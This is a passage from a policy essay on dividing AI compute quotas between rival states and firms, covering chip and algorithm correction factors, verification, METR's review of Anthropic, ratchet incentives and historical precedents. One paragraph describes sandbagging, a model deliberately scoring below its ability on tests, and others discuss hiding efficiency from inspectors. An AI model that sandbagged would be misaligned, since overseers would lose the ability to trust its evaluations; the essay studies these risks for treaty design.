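| Nvidia moves to its next generation (quota counts chips) | 7 | 17.5 | 0.4 times |
| Programmers tune the Ascend's software | 3.2 | 1.1 | 2.9 times |
| Lag in algorithms shrinks from 7 to 3 months | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 times |
| Lag in algorithms grows from 7 to 9 months | 2.8 | 3.8 | 0.7 times |

The errors could favor either state, so neither can be sure that it would gain from a fixed factor. The chip example comes from Epoch AI's forecast for 2027, and it applies only if the treaty sets one ratio for "Nvidia chips" and another for "Ascends". An annex with a separate entry for each chip model would avoid most of that error. Old chips would keep their ratios, and new ones would be counted at their rated speed until someone tested them.

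If the lag in algorithms stays the same, so does the factor, even though both sides' methods improve. Each month added to or removed from the lag changes the correct factor by about 16%. A change in the pace of progress has a larger effect. If that pace doubled on a logarithmic scale, to 36-fold a year, the factor for a seven-month lag would rise from 2.8 to about 8. A similar speedup may have happened with reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that they were improving two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures of capability. However, those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, and algorithms may not account for all of the speedup.

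Limits on loss would have aged badly too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, going from 0.76 to a limit at 0.70 would take almost three years. At the new rate it would take less than five months. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that part of the acceleration is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.)

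Negotiators have three ways to deal with this. One is to fix the factor for the life of the agreement, which gives everyone certainty and avoids repeated arguments. But the errors in the table would build up until one side wanted to leave.

An automatic formula would react fastest. The treaty could, for example, define B's algorithm factor as 6^(m/12), where m is its lag in months on a named index, and update it whenever a developer released a new model. But the formula would also repeat its errors automatically. If B fell behind because Huawei couldn't make enough chips, the formula would raise a quota that B was already unable to fill. The formula could also break if the index changed its scale, as one index has already done. GPT-5 scored about 2.7 on that index's original scale and 150 on the current one.

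Experts can catch such mistakes at scheduled recalculations, but they have to meet often. To keep the algorithm factor within 25% of the correct value, they would need to revise it before the lag changed by about six weeks. Cutting a quota is also harder than raising one, because a state that has filled an ownership quota would have to switch off chips it has already paid for. A quota in chip-hours would make cuts easier, because the state could keep the chips and run them for less time.

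A combination looks more workable than any of these alone. New chips could enter the annex automatically at their rated speed, because manufacturers publish the figures and releases are easy to spot. Experts could then replace these entries with measured ratios at yearly reviews. The algorithm factor is the hardest to update and the most likely to be wrong, so if negotiators include one, they would do well to cap it and let it expire unless both sides renew it.

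## Could the adjustment be checked without exposing secrets or inviting manipulation?

Inspectors could check a correction for chips fairly well but could hardly check one for algorithms. They can count chips and time them on a public model without learning any secrets. To measure algorithmic efficiency, they would need to see a developer's best training methods, and they could never be sure that the developer had shown them. An adjusted quota would also give every party a reason to hide those methods, because appearing less efficient would entitle it to more chips. Slower or capped corrections weaken this incentive but make the quota less accurate.

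### What inspectors can see for themselves

The number of chips is the easiest thing to check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, seven of which include on-site inspectors. They expect inspections to work for the chips a state declares, because inspectors who are unsure what a facility is doing can have its power cut.

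Undeclared chips are the weak point in verification. Satellite images reliably reveal data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, but smaller ones are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. Epoch AI has located facilities housing only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large facilities.

Inspectors can also test chip speed by picking chips at random and timing them on an openly published model, which requires no secrets from anyone. But the result depends on software. The Shenzhen engineers' tuning nearly tripled the work a 910C did, so an owner who brought untuned software to the test could end up with almost three times as many chips as it should have. One safeguard would be to let the rival's engineers tune the sample chips too, and to count the higher result. The rival would want the chips to do well, because faster chips use up more of the owner's quota.

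Utilization in real training is harder to measure. Inspectors can observe the running time and the number of chips, but the amount of useful arithmetic depends on the model's architecture and the amount of training text, which developers often keep secret. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centers keep a register of what their chips do. Inspectors would re-run a sample of the declared work in a data center that both sides trusted not to leak, and check that the results matched. Scher and Thiergart call such a data center "a tall order", but they are more hopeful about a tamper-resistant processor that sits beside each chip and compares the chip's memory with the declared work. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

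*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could not verify rules about data center computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including rapid algorithmic progress and training runs spread over many small sites. But it considers whether a state could show that it was following a rule. Verifying a quota factor is harder because it requires establishing a number.

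None of the 34 types of mechanism that Koopmanschap and Barten list measures the quality of a developer's algorithms. A reference training run might measure it without revealing much. Some Nvidia chips can run a program in a sealed environment that accepts only code both sides have approved and hides each side's sensitive data from the other. In principle, the two states could learn only how many operations the run took and how well the model scored. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand attack by a well-resourced state, and they think the science of evaluating models is in its early stages.

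The main problem is that a sealed test can prove which code ran, but not that the developer has no better code. Better security would not solve this. The score shows only the developer's minimum efficiency, whereas a state asking for a larger quota has to prove that its developers are no more efficient than their scores.

| Layer | What inspectors can measure | What the owner must reveal | Maturity |
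|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Chips at declared sites | Where the sites are | Usable now; small hidden sites are the gap |
| Speed of chips | Throughput of samples on a public model | Its best software | Usable now for small samples |
| Utilization | Running time, number of chips | Model architecture, amount of text, code | Needs years of development |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Operations and score in a supervised run | Its best training methods and data | No way to show that nothing is missing |

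### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best test so far of what outsiders can learn about the last layer. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they received metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.)

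Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes two limits to METR's review. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews without asking to try the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the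 acceleration.

This range is too wide for setting quotas. The factor of 2.8 for a seven-month lag would become about 4 if algorithms improved 1.3 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, and about 23 if they improved three times as fast. METR was not trying to estimate such a factor, and a reference run might be more precise. But it is a bit worrying that people with this much access could not estimate the pace more precisely.

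They also couldn't tell how far to trust the starting point. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Inspectors who suspected a state of understating its efficiency could easily face the same ambiguity.

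Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the missing material. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress. Those estimates are the closest to what an algorithm factor would require.

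According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but called the details commercially sensitive. Anthropic's fear that even bare numbers would help its competitors is plausible, because rivals can learn where to look for gains from an estimate of how much one stage of training has improved.

The assessment also showed how a developer's public account can differ from its private one. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in a private version, the company put its central estimate just below two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and then said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*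 (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July. Anthropic had no quota to gain, and the difference may have come from cautious wording, but only someone who had read both versions could have noticed it.

METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill. It noted that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions, and Anthropic halted one planned check halfway through, on how the company divides compute between capabilities and safety. OpenAI signed up four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that they have less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Treaty inspectors would need access that the inspected party could not withdraw.

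### Disclosure between rival states

Anthropic showed this evidence to a US nonprofit it had invited in, then withheld it from the public to keep it from competitors. Under a treaty, the party reviewing such evidence would be a rival government with competing developers. If US and Chinese developers would not show each other the evidence voluntarily, their governments would have to force them to or find a way to do without it.

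The check could copy Anthropic's arrangement, in which evaluators see the sensitive information and publish only their conclusions. The US government would then have to take an inspectorate's word that Chinese developers need, say, 2.3 times as much compute. If the US quota were 100,000 H100-equivalents, each 0.1 added to that factor would give China another 10,000. It seems unlikely that either government would accept such a number on trust, especially if the inspectors disagreed among themselves, as METR's team did.

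Alternatively, each government could send its own experts, who would take home what they learned. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state believes that the openness it needs to prove compliance will make it less secure. The tradeoff is worse for algorithms than for most weapons, because a state that learns a rival's training method can use it in its next run, whereas learning how many missiles a rival has doesn't give a state any missiles. The inspection could therefore close the gap it was supposed to measure, and the leading state would lose the most.

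Any inspectorate would also attract thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. An organization that held the methods of leading US and Chinese developers would be a much more valuable target, and its attackers would include states.

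### The reward for looking inefficient

Suppose state A is allowed to own 100,000 H100-equivalents, and state B's developers need twice as many operations for the same result. With a full correction for algorithms, B is allowed 200,000, which do the same work as A's 100,000. If B persuades the inspectors that its developers need 2.5 times as many operations, it gets 250,000 and can do 25% more work than A.

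A has a similar incentive to understate its efficiency. If A's developers appear 20% less efficient than they are, B's quota falls to 160,000 and A ends up 25% ahead. If both states understate their efficiency by the same proportion, the errors cancel, because the adjustment depends only on the ratio between the two. But neither state can count on that, and each has a reason to understate a little more in case the other does.

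The formula also weakens the incentive to improve efficiency. If inspectors could measure efficiency perfectly and update the quota at once, B's effective compute would stay at 100,000 however good its algorithms became. With methods that were 25% better, B would need 160,000 H100-equivalents instead of 200,000 to reach that level. This would save B about $1.6 billion at the price Epoch AI assumed for the Ascend 950DT, but it would not help B catch up with A.

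These incentives affect governments more than companies. A company that finds a better method gets ahead of its domestic competitors immediately, while all of them share the cut in the national quota. Companies would therefore probably keep improving their algorithms, and their government would have the stronger motive to hide the results.

### The ratchet effect

Economists know this problem from Soviet-style planning, where planners based each factory's next target on its past output. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Martin Weitzman, 1980) models it. Suppose a factory has a target of 100 tons and earns a bonus of one ruble for every ton above it. If the manager raises output to 110 tons, the factory earns 10 rubles. But next year's target is then 110, so producing 110 tons again earns nothing. Over five years, the factory gets the same 10 rubles whether it raises output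 in the first year or the last, so the manager gains nothing by raising it early.

In Weitzman's model, the manager keeps only part of the reward for producing more:

share of reward kept = r / (r + λ)

Here λ is the share of any extra output that planners add to the next target, and r is the yearly rate at which the manager discounts the future. If planners add all of the extra output and the manager discounts at 10%, the manager keeps 0.1/1.1, or 9%, of the reward. If they add only 30%, the manager keeps 25%. A higher discount rate weakens the effect. A government that expects the next year or two to decide who leads in AI might discount at 100%, and would then keep half the reward even with full adjustment.

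In the quota example, suppose B's developers become 25% more efficient just after a yearly review. For one year, B's 200,000 H100-equivalents do the work of 125,000 of A's. At the next review, the inspectors notice and cut B's quota to 160,000, so B has to switch off a fifth of its chips and its effective compute falls back to 100,000. If B had hidden the improvement, it would have kept all its chips and stayed at 125,000.

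### Slower, capped and one-time corrections

An agreement can reduce the ratchet effect by making the quota respond less to new measurements. The table applies several rules to B's 25% improvement. The middle column gives the extra effective compute B would keep over five years if it reported honestly, as a share of what it would gain if its quota never changed.

| Rule | Share of the gain B keeps | B's effective compute compared with A's |
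|---|---|---|
| Full correction every year | 20% | 25% too high for one year, then equal |
| Half the remaining correction every year | 39% | 25% too high at first, 2% by the fifth year |
| Full correction every three years | 60% | 25% too high for three years, then equal |
| One correction, at signing | 100% | 25% too high throughout |
| Yearly correction, factor capped at 1.5 | 100% | 6% too low (25% too low before the improvement) |

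Longer intervals let B keep more of its gain, but they also let errors last longer. Over three years, an error could easily grow to several times 25%.

A one-time correction removes the ratchet after signing, because nothing B does later can change its quota. But it makes manipulating the measurement before signing much more valuable. If that measurement made B's developers look 25% less efficient than they were, B would benefit for as long as the treaty lasted. Negotiators could reduce this risk by using only models released before the talks began, when nobody had a quota to gain. But those models would be out of date, and their developers have mostly kept the training compute secret.

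With a cap of 1.5, B's quota is 150,000 both before the improvement, when its true factor is 2, and after it, when the factor is 1.6. B therefore has no reason to hide the improvement or avoid making it, but it never gets full compensation. States below the cap can still cheat, but the cap limits how much they gain. A state whose true factor is 1.3 could gain at most 15% by claiming 1.5, and one that was really A's equal could gain 50%. A low cap is probably the best of these rules if the parties distrust each other, although the lower it is, the less the correction achieves.

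### How far public models limit understatement

A developer can't easily understate its abilities to inspectors while selling strong models to customers. Companies release models to earn money, and independent organizations test them within days. If Moonshot's public model scores close to the best US models, China can't plausibly tell inspectors that its developers have no comparable models. This is the best reason to think that understatement would be limited.

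However, the quota depends on capability per operation, and benchmarks measure only capability. A state could accept its public scores but claim that its developers had used more compute than they did, to look less efficient and get a larger quota. Nobody outside Moonshot can currently rule that out for Kimi K3, whose training compute is only an estimate. Under a treaty, the registers of chip activity would help, since a developer couldn't claim more operations than its declared chips had time to perform. A state that secretly trained on undeclared chips would seem to get more out of its declared operations, which would reduce its quota.

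Unreleased models are a bigger gap. Mowshowitz points out that, from Anthropic's public models alone, someone could argue that the company's pace had not changed apart from one jump. METR's estimate of 1.9 times relied on scores for internal models. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a developer that keeps its best methods out of its products for three months will have products that understate its efficiency by a factor of 1.6, or 2.4 if it waits six months. Competition for customers normally keeps such delays short, but a government that stood to gain a larger quota could ask its developers to wait.

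A developer might also make a model score below its real ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Harack and colleagues list it among the open-ended challenges of model evaluation. Sandbagging is a serious concern for a model that only inspectors see. It is less of a concern for a model sold as a product, because poor performance loses customers and thousands of users with no stake in the quota are trying to get good work out of it.

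Public evidence would therefore restrain some parties much more than others. Anyone can test a model with public weights, such as Meituan's LongCat-2.0, for as long as they like. Outsiders know much less about a company that keeps its strongest models for internal use, and they may know nothing about a military project.

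## Should quotas differ between actors?

Adjusting a quota for weak chips is easier to defend than adjusting it for weak algorithms. Export controls cause part of the gap in chips, and inspectors can measure that gap. A gap in algorithms can close suddenly if methods leak, and a state that had received extra chips because of that gap would then exceed the safe level by the full amount of the adjustment. If the aim is to keep everyone below a dangerous capability, the better rule is probably one cap for all, set low enough to keep even the most efficient developer below that capability, with any compensation given in something other than chips.

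### Five ways to divide a limit

Suppose two states have the same type of chip. The leading state owns 900,000 H100-equivalents and the lagging state 100,000, the 9-to-1 ratio that Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives for the United States and China. The lagging state has four times as many people, and its developers need twice as many operations for the same result. The two states agree to cut their combined stock to 200,000. Suppose that anyone with the leading state's methods and more than 70,000 H100-equivalents could build a dangerous model.

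The table shows what each standard would give them. Effective compute is in H100-equivalents run with the leading state's methods.

| Standard | Quotas (leading, lagging) | Effective compute (leading, lagging) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | none | 900,000 and 50,000 | 18 to 1 |
| Equal nominal quotas | 100,000 and 100,000 | 100,000 and 50,000 | 2 to 1 |
| Equal capability | 67,000 and 133,000 | 67,000 and 67,000 | 1 to 1 |
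| Share of existing holdings | 180,000 and 20,000 | 180,000 and 10,000 | 18 to 1 |
| Population | 40,000 and 160,000 | 40,000 and 80,000 | 1 to 2 |
| One ceiling, low enough for the most efficient actor | 70,000 and 70,000 | 70,000 and 35,000 | 2 to 1 |

Equal nominal quotas eliminate the leading state's ninefold lead in chips while preserving its twofold lead in methods. The leading state scraps 800,000 H100-equivalents and the lagging state none, so it's a bit misleading to say that these quotas favor the leader.

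The AI Futures Project, the group behind Dean and Larsen's proposal, also published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that supports the equal-capability standard. According to a summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan would let companies in several countries reach comparable capability so that no single project builds an overwhelming lead.

Dividing quotas by existing holdings cuts everyone by the same percentage, roughly as the naval treaties between the world wars did. But it rewards whoever builds the most before the baseline date. It also needs a definition of "holdings". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were on US soil in May 2025, but a count by owner would also credit the US with American companies' clusters abroad.

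Setting quotas by population gives the opposite result. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but less than 1% of its AI compute, according to *LLM Harms* (2025). This inequality is serious, but most people need access to good models rather than a national program to train them. A population standard therefore makes much more sense for an inference quota than for a training quota. In the example, applying it to all compute would push the lagging state past the danger line.

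Most treaty drafts come closest to the last standard. Scholefield, Martin and Barten's (2025) review, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that most proposals regulate models above a common training threshold. Scher and colleagues based their limits on what the best existing models could do with a given amount of hardware, which in effect ties the cap to the most efficient developers.

Only the equal-capability standard and the common ceiling keep both states below the danger line in this example. The two rules lead to very different outcomes if the lagging state's methods improve.

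### The case for adjustment

Without a quota, a lagging state can make up for poor methods by buying more chips. An equal quota prevents this but leaves the leader's advantage in place. If the agreement also restricts research, as Scher and colleagues' draft does, the lagging state could be stuck at half the leader's effective compute for as long as the agreement lasts. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently in second place.

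The worry about compliance has some theoretical support. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modeled a 36-month pause in AI development between a leading state and a following state, either of which could secretly resume development. The pause can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either state gains from cooperating. Each state expects to keep the share of control over AI that it would have won in a race. The pause can hold for 18.9 months if the shares are equal, 10.8 months if the leader expects 55%, and 2.9 months if the leader expects 60%.

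This happens because the follower has less to lose by cheating. With a 45% share instead of 50%, complying is worth 2.32 units to it instead of 2.50, while successful cheating is still worth 3.20. Gan picked these payoffs for illustration, so the direction of the effect matters more than the dates.

The claim that a lagging state has little reason to *join* is weaker. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique of Plan A, one of the plan's authors replies that the party falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal than the leader. The example supports this, since equal quotas would shrink the lagging state's disadvantage from 18-fold to twofold. But the reply assumes that the lagging state expects to stay behind. The critic doubts that China does, given its lead in batteries, power plants, industrial robots and much else. A state that expects to catch up would compare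 an equal quota with that future, and might find the quota a poor bargain.

### The case against

Moving from equal nominal quotas to equal capability takes away a third of the leading state's quota only because its researchers found better methods. Its government could fairly object that it had funded that research, often at great expense, and that the lagging state had not. The objection is weaker, but still stands, if the methods came from published work or from researchers trained abroad.

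A correction also brings more actors to the most dangerous level of capability that the agreement allows, and a limit that seems strict for one actor can be far too loose for several. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule under which no company may incur more than a 1% existential risk per month. One company at that limit would run a risk of about 11% over a year. Five companies at the limit would together run a risk of about 45% if their risks were independent.

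Plan A's supporters would answer that a single dominant project is dangerous too, because whoever controls it could dominate everyone else. How to weigh this tradeoff depends on whether one worries more about accidents or the abuse of power. Even if dominance is the greater worry, the lagging state need not get extra chips, since a lower cap on the leader also reduces dominance.

The last complaint is that an adjusted quota rewards inefficiency. The European Union faced a similar problem when it gave factories free pollution permits, and it responded by rewarding efficiency instead.

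### The EU's benchmark for emissions

Under the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), a plant needs one allowance for each ton of carbon dioxide it emits. Many industrial plants get some allowances free, to discourage them from moving abroad. According to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*, the basic formula is

free allowances = benchmark × past production

The benchmark is the average emissions per unit of product at the 10% most efficient plants. The Commission's principle is "one product = one benchmark", so a plant gets no extra allowances for using older technology, burning a dirtier fuel or having a less convenient location.

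Suppose three plants each make a million tons of the same product a year, and the benchmark is one ton of emissions per ton of product. The first plant emits 1 million tons, the second 1.3 million and the third 1.8 million. In a sector with full free allocation, each gets 1 million allowances. The first plant has enough, the second must buy 300,000 more and the third must buy 800,000 more.

The third plant could do even worse. López Hernández (2026), in *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system*, a European Parliament briefing, explains that plants in the dirtiest fifth can lose 20% of their free allowances if they lack an approved plan for reaching climate neutrality. The third plant would then have to buy a million allowances. When total demand for free allowances exceeds the supply, regulators cut every plant's share by the same proportion, except for the most efficient 10%.

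A compute quota on this model would give each state the number of operations that the most efficient developers need for a given result. The lagging state in the example would get no extra compute, so it would have to improve its methods. An inefficient factory can pay for the allowances it lacks and keep producing, but a lagging state could buy more quota only if its rival agreed to sell.

A more basic difference is that an efficient cement plant does less harm per ton of a product the EU wants, while an efficient AI developer gets a more capable model from the same compute, and capability is what the quota is meant to limit. The EU's rule is therefore good evidence that regulators can refuse to compensate inefficiency, but not that rewarding efficiency would make AI safer.

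The EU's experience also shows that updating benchmarks can cause political disputes even before the new values take effect. Before the 2026–2030 values took effect, Italy, Czechia, Greece, Poland and Romania asked the Commission to freeze the old ones, and Spain wanted separate values for different industrial temperatures. Seventeen member states voted for the update, five voted against and five abstained. The details of measurement were worth a lot of money. The regulation, published on EUR-Lex, counts emissions from purchased electricity in some benchmarks, and López Hernández values the new approach at about €4 billion in extra free allowances.

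The new values are based on data from 2021 and 2022 and can fall by at most 2.5% a year, which is tolerable for cement. But if AI algorithms improve sixfold a year, the operations needed for a fixed result fall by 83% a year, and a benchmark based on four-year-old data would be wrong by a factor of more than a thousand.

### The safety test

Let E be the largest amount of effective compute that anyone can safely have, and let a be a developer's algorithmic efficiency. A quota Q is safe if

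Q × a ≤ E

A uniform cap has to be tight enough to keep the most efficient developer, the one with the highest a, within the safe level E. This leaves the others below that level, which looks wasteful. An adjusted quota of E/a brings each actor up to the safe level, but it is safe only while the less efficient actors don't become more efficient.

If the lagging state obtains the leader's methods, its efficiency rises to the leader's level and its effective compute rises to E times the correction factor. The table shows the result for the danger line of 70,000 H100-equivalents.

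| Correction for algorithms | Lagging state's quota | Effective compute before the leak | After the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (true gap is 2) | 70,000 | 35,000 | 70,000 |
| 1.6 (three-month lag) | 112,000 | 70,000 | 112,000 |
| 2 | 140,000 | 70,000 | 140,000 |
| 3.8 (nine-month lag) | 266,000 | 70,000 | 266,000 |

With a uniform cap, the leak raises the lagging state only to the leader's level, but with a correction of 2, it gives the lagging state twice the safe amount and twice what the leader has. Inspectors might not notice, because no chips have moved and the declared operations are unchanged. If they did notice, the lagging state would have to switch off half its chips, but it could do a year's worth of permitted training in six months while the parties argued.

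The correction is therefore most dangerous when it is largest, because a state nine months behind would get the most extra chips and would also gain the most from a successful theft.

Parrack calls the US lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it over by distilling models or stealing weights and methods, and notes that leading companies are not on track to withstand a state attacker. The lagging state could also catch up through its own research. Barnett thinks rival states already have enough hardware for current algorithmic innovation, and extra chips would let their researchers run more experiments. So a larger quota meant to offset weak algorithms would help the state improve them, and the quota would become out of date as they improved.

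Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much time the leader would lose. A follower six months behind needs 12.0 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. With as much research compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, even though Gan assumes in this case that it learns nothing from the leader. Deterring it from cheating then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's baseline monitoring cost, a pause is possible only if catching up takes at least 6.9 months, so the two states could not start one. Halving the cost would lower the requirement to about 3.5 months and make a pause possible.

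These figures describe a secret breakout from a pause, not ordinary compliance with a quota, and the inputs are again illustrative. But taken with Gan's result on unequal shares, they suggest that the follower complies more readily when it expects a larger share of the benefits, and that the leader is in more danger when the follower has more compute. Negotiators could therefore try to give the follower more benefits without giving it more chips.

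Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario of this sort. The US, which has about 80% of the world's AI chips, agrees to slow its AI development, and China checks that it does. In return, China might also get access to the previous generation of US models or a direct share of the economic gains. Sharing the gains is safer, because access to the models would allow some distillation. The leading state could also share its methods under a uniform cap. Both states in the example would then have 70,000 in effective compute, making them equal without giving either more chips. The leader would probably hate this option, but it is less dangerous than giving its rival 140,000 H100-equivalents and hoping that the same methods never leak.

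A uniform cap isn't safe forever either. Scher and colleagues say their hardware limits appear safe "at least when using AI algorithms from mid-2025", and they would restrict algorithm research for that reason. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the same hardware would be about 15 times as productive after eighteen months. Scholefield and colleagues cite Heim and Koessler, who would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty calls for a review at least once a year. At that rate of progress, the cap would have to fall by about a quarter at each two-monthly review, or by about five-sixths at each yearly one.

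The parties would still need to estimate how good the best methods are, and the leader could understate the quality of its methods to get a looser cap. But they would need only that one estimate, and could allow for error by setting the cap lower for everyone. With an adjusted quota, an error in the ratio favors one rival.

### Chips and algorithms as separate claims

A lagging state has a stronger claim to compensation if its rival caused the disadvantage. US export controls keep the best Nvidia chips and the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so it would be odd for US negotiators to treat the resulting gap as if the US had no part in it. They could reply that the controls were a legitimate security measure. But by signing an agreement to limit both sides' AI, the US would have accepted another way to address at least part of that security problem.

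However, the controls don't explain the whole gap. An opinion piece in The Washington Times reported in May 2026 that companies had not completed any sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, although the US had allowed them since January. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified that China's own policy was an obstacle. A state that turns down better chips to build up its domestic industry has a weaker case for asking its rival to compensate for the gap.

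US export controls may also change again. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes them as between a transactional approach to China and much stricter enforcement, with a middle path more likely than either. A quota adjustment that compensated for the controls would have to change with them.

A more direct remedy would be to let the lagging state buy Nvidia chips up to its quota. In the earlier example, it would match the leading state by buying 29,000 B300s, with no conversion ratio to negotiate. The US might worry that China would keep the chips if the agreement collapsed. But adjusting China's quota instead is not obviously safer, because a full correction for training would leave China with about 264,000 Ascends, which could do as much training as the B300s and about three times as much inference.

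If one state's developers have better algorithms simply because they are more skilled researchers, the other state has lost nothing it was entitled to. It is hard to say how much of the gap in algorithms comes from skill. Anthropic, which supports strict controls, writes that Chinese companies have "world-class talent" and that compute limits their ability to keep up. If so, part of the gap in algorithms is an indirect effect of the gap in chips, because researchers with fewer chips can test fewer ideas. But Anthropic also says the Chinese companies have stayed close through distillation and loopholes in the controls, which would mean that some of their apparent efficiency came from their rivals.

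Barnett's finding suggests the opposite. If rival states have enough hardware to develop new algorithms, export controls explain little of the remaining difference. No one has separated its causes well enough to quantify them. Even if someone had, the safety test would count against adjusting quotas for algorithms.

### Firms within one state

The same standards apply to companies under one government, but their case for adjustment is weaker. Companies in the same country also use different hardware. Dean and Larsen's example compute log lists Nvidia GB200s and H100s alongside Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. But no export control forces an American company to use a particular chip, so a company that chose badly has little reason to expect a larger quota.

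Current proposals mostly limit a percentage of each company's compute, which preserves existing differences between companies. Dean and Larsen estimate that capping the share spent on making models more capable at 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay a rapid takeoff in AI capabilities by about a year. A company with a million H100-equivalents could use 150,000 for this research, and a company with 100,000 could use 15,000. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring at least 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Either rule would slow the whole industry without letting small companies catch up.

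Equal quotas would favor small companies, and some people want that for reasons unrelated to safety. *LLM Harms* reports that antitrust scholars have proposed compute quotas to curb monopolies, modeled on limits on how much radio spectrum one telecom company may hold. The regulator would have to count companies under common ownership as one, or a large company could split itself up to collect several quotas.

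Leaks are at least as dangerous among firms as among states, since employees can move to a competitor. Giving extra compute to a company with poor methods would be unsafe for the same reason as giving it to a state with poor methods. But a government has better options than rival states do, because it can order every company to disclose its methods to the same regulator and can subsidize smaller ones.

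Limits could also differ according to danger instead of disadvantage. Under Lifland and colleagues' preferred system, independent assessors would estimate the risk each company creates and stop any company that exceeded a maximum. A company could then go further if it had a strong case that its models were safe. It might choose an algorithm that was ten times less efficient but safer, because this would lower its assessed risk, but it would get no extra allowance for inefficiency alone. Risk estimates are subjective, however, and Lifland and colleagues accept that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them more easily than a simple percentage.

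## Have states ever adjusted a quota for quality?

States have adjusted quotas for quality several times, mostly by measuring things a rival could see, such as the caliber of a ship's guns or the length of a fishing boat. General formulas were much less successful. The United States proposed one for cruisers in 1929, but within a year negotiators replaced it with a fixed exchange rate for three ships. In the nuclear talks of the 1970s, the US and the Soviet Union first agreed to unequal numbers that partly offset a difference in quality, but Congress objected and the next accord set equal numbers. None of these agreements corrected for skill or secret methods, which an adjustment for algorithms would have to do.

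### Counting warships by the ton

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships and battle cruisers for Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.66 : 1.66. Britain and the United States were allowed 525,000 tons each, and Japan 315,000.

The parties agreed on a common unit, "standard displacement", which was the weight of a ship fully manned and equipped for sea, with ammunition and stores but without fuel. Excluding fuel meant that a navy that had to cross an ocean didn't use up its quota on oil. A ton counted the same for every country. The treaty capped the quality of ships rather than adjusting quotas for it. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, which kept the remaining differences between ships fairly small.

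Japan wanted something in return for its lower total. The US agreed not to add bases or defenses in the Pacific any farther west than Alaska, Hawaii and Panama, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones, and Naval Arms Limitation*, a lecture on the US Navy's role in the talks (Braisted, 1991). This gave Japan a safer western Pacific instead of more ships, which is a useful precedent for compensating a weaker party with something other than a larger quota.

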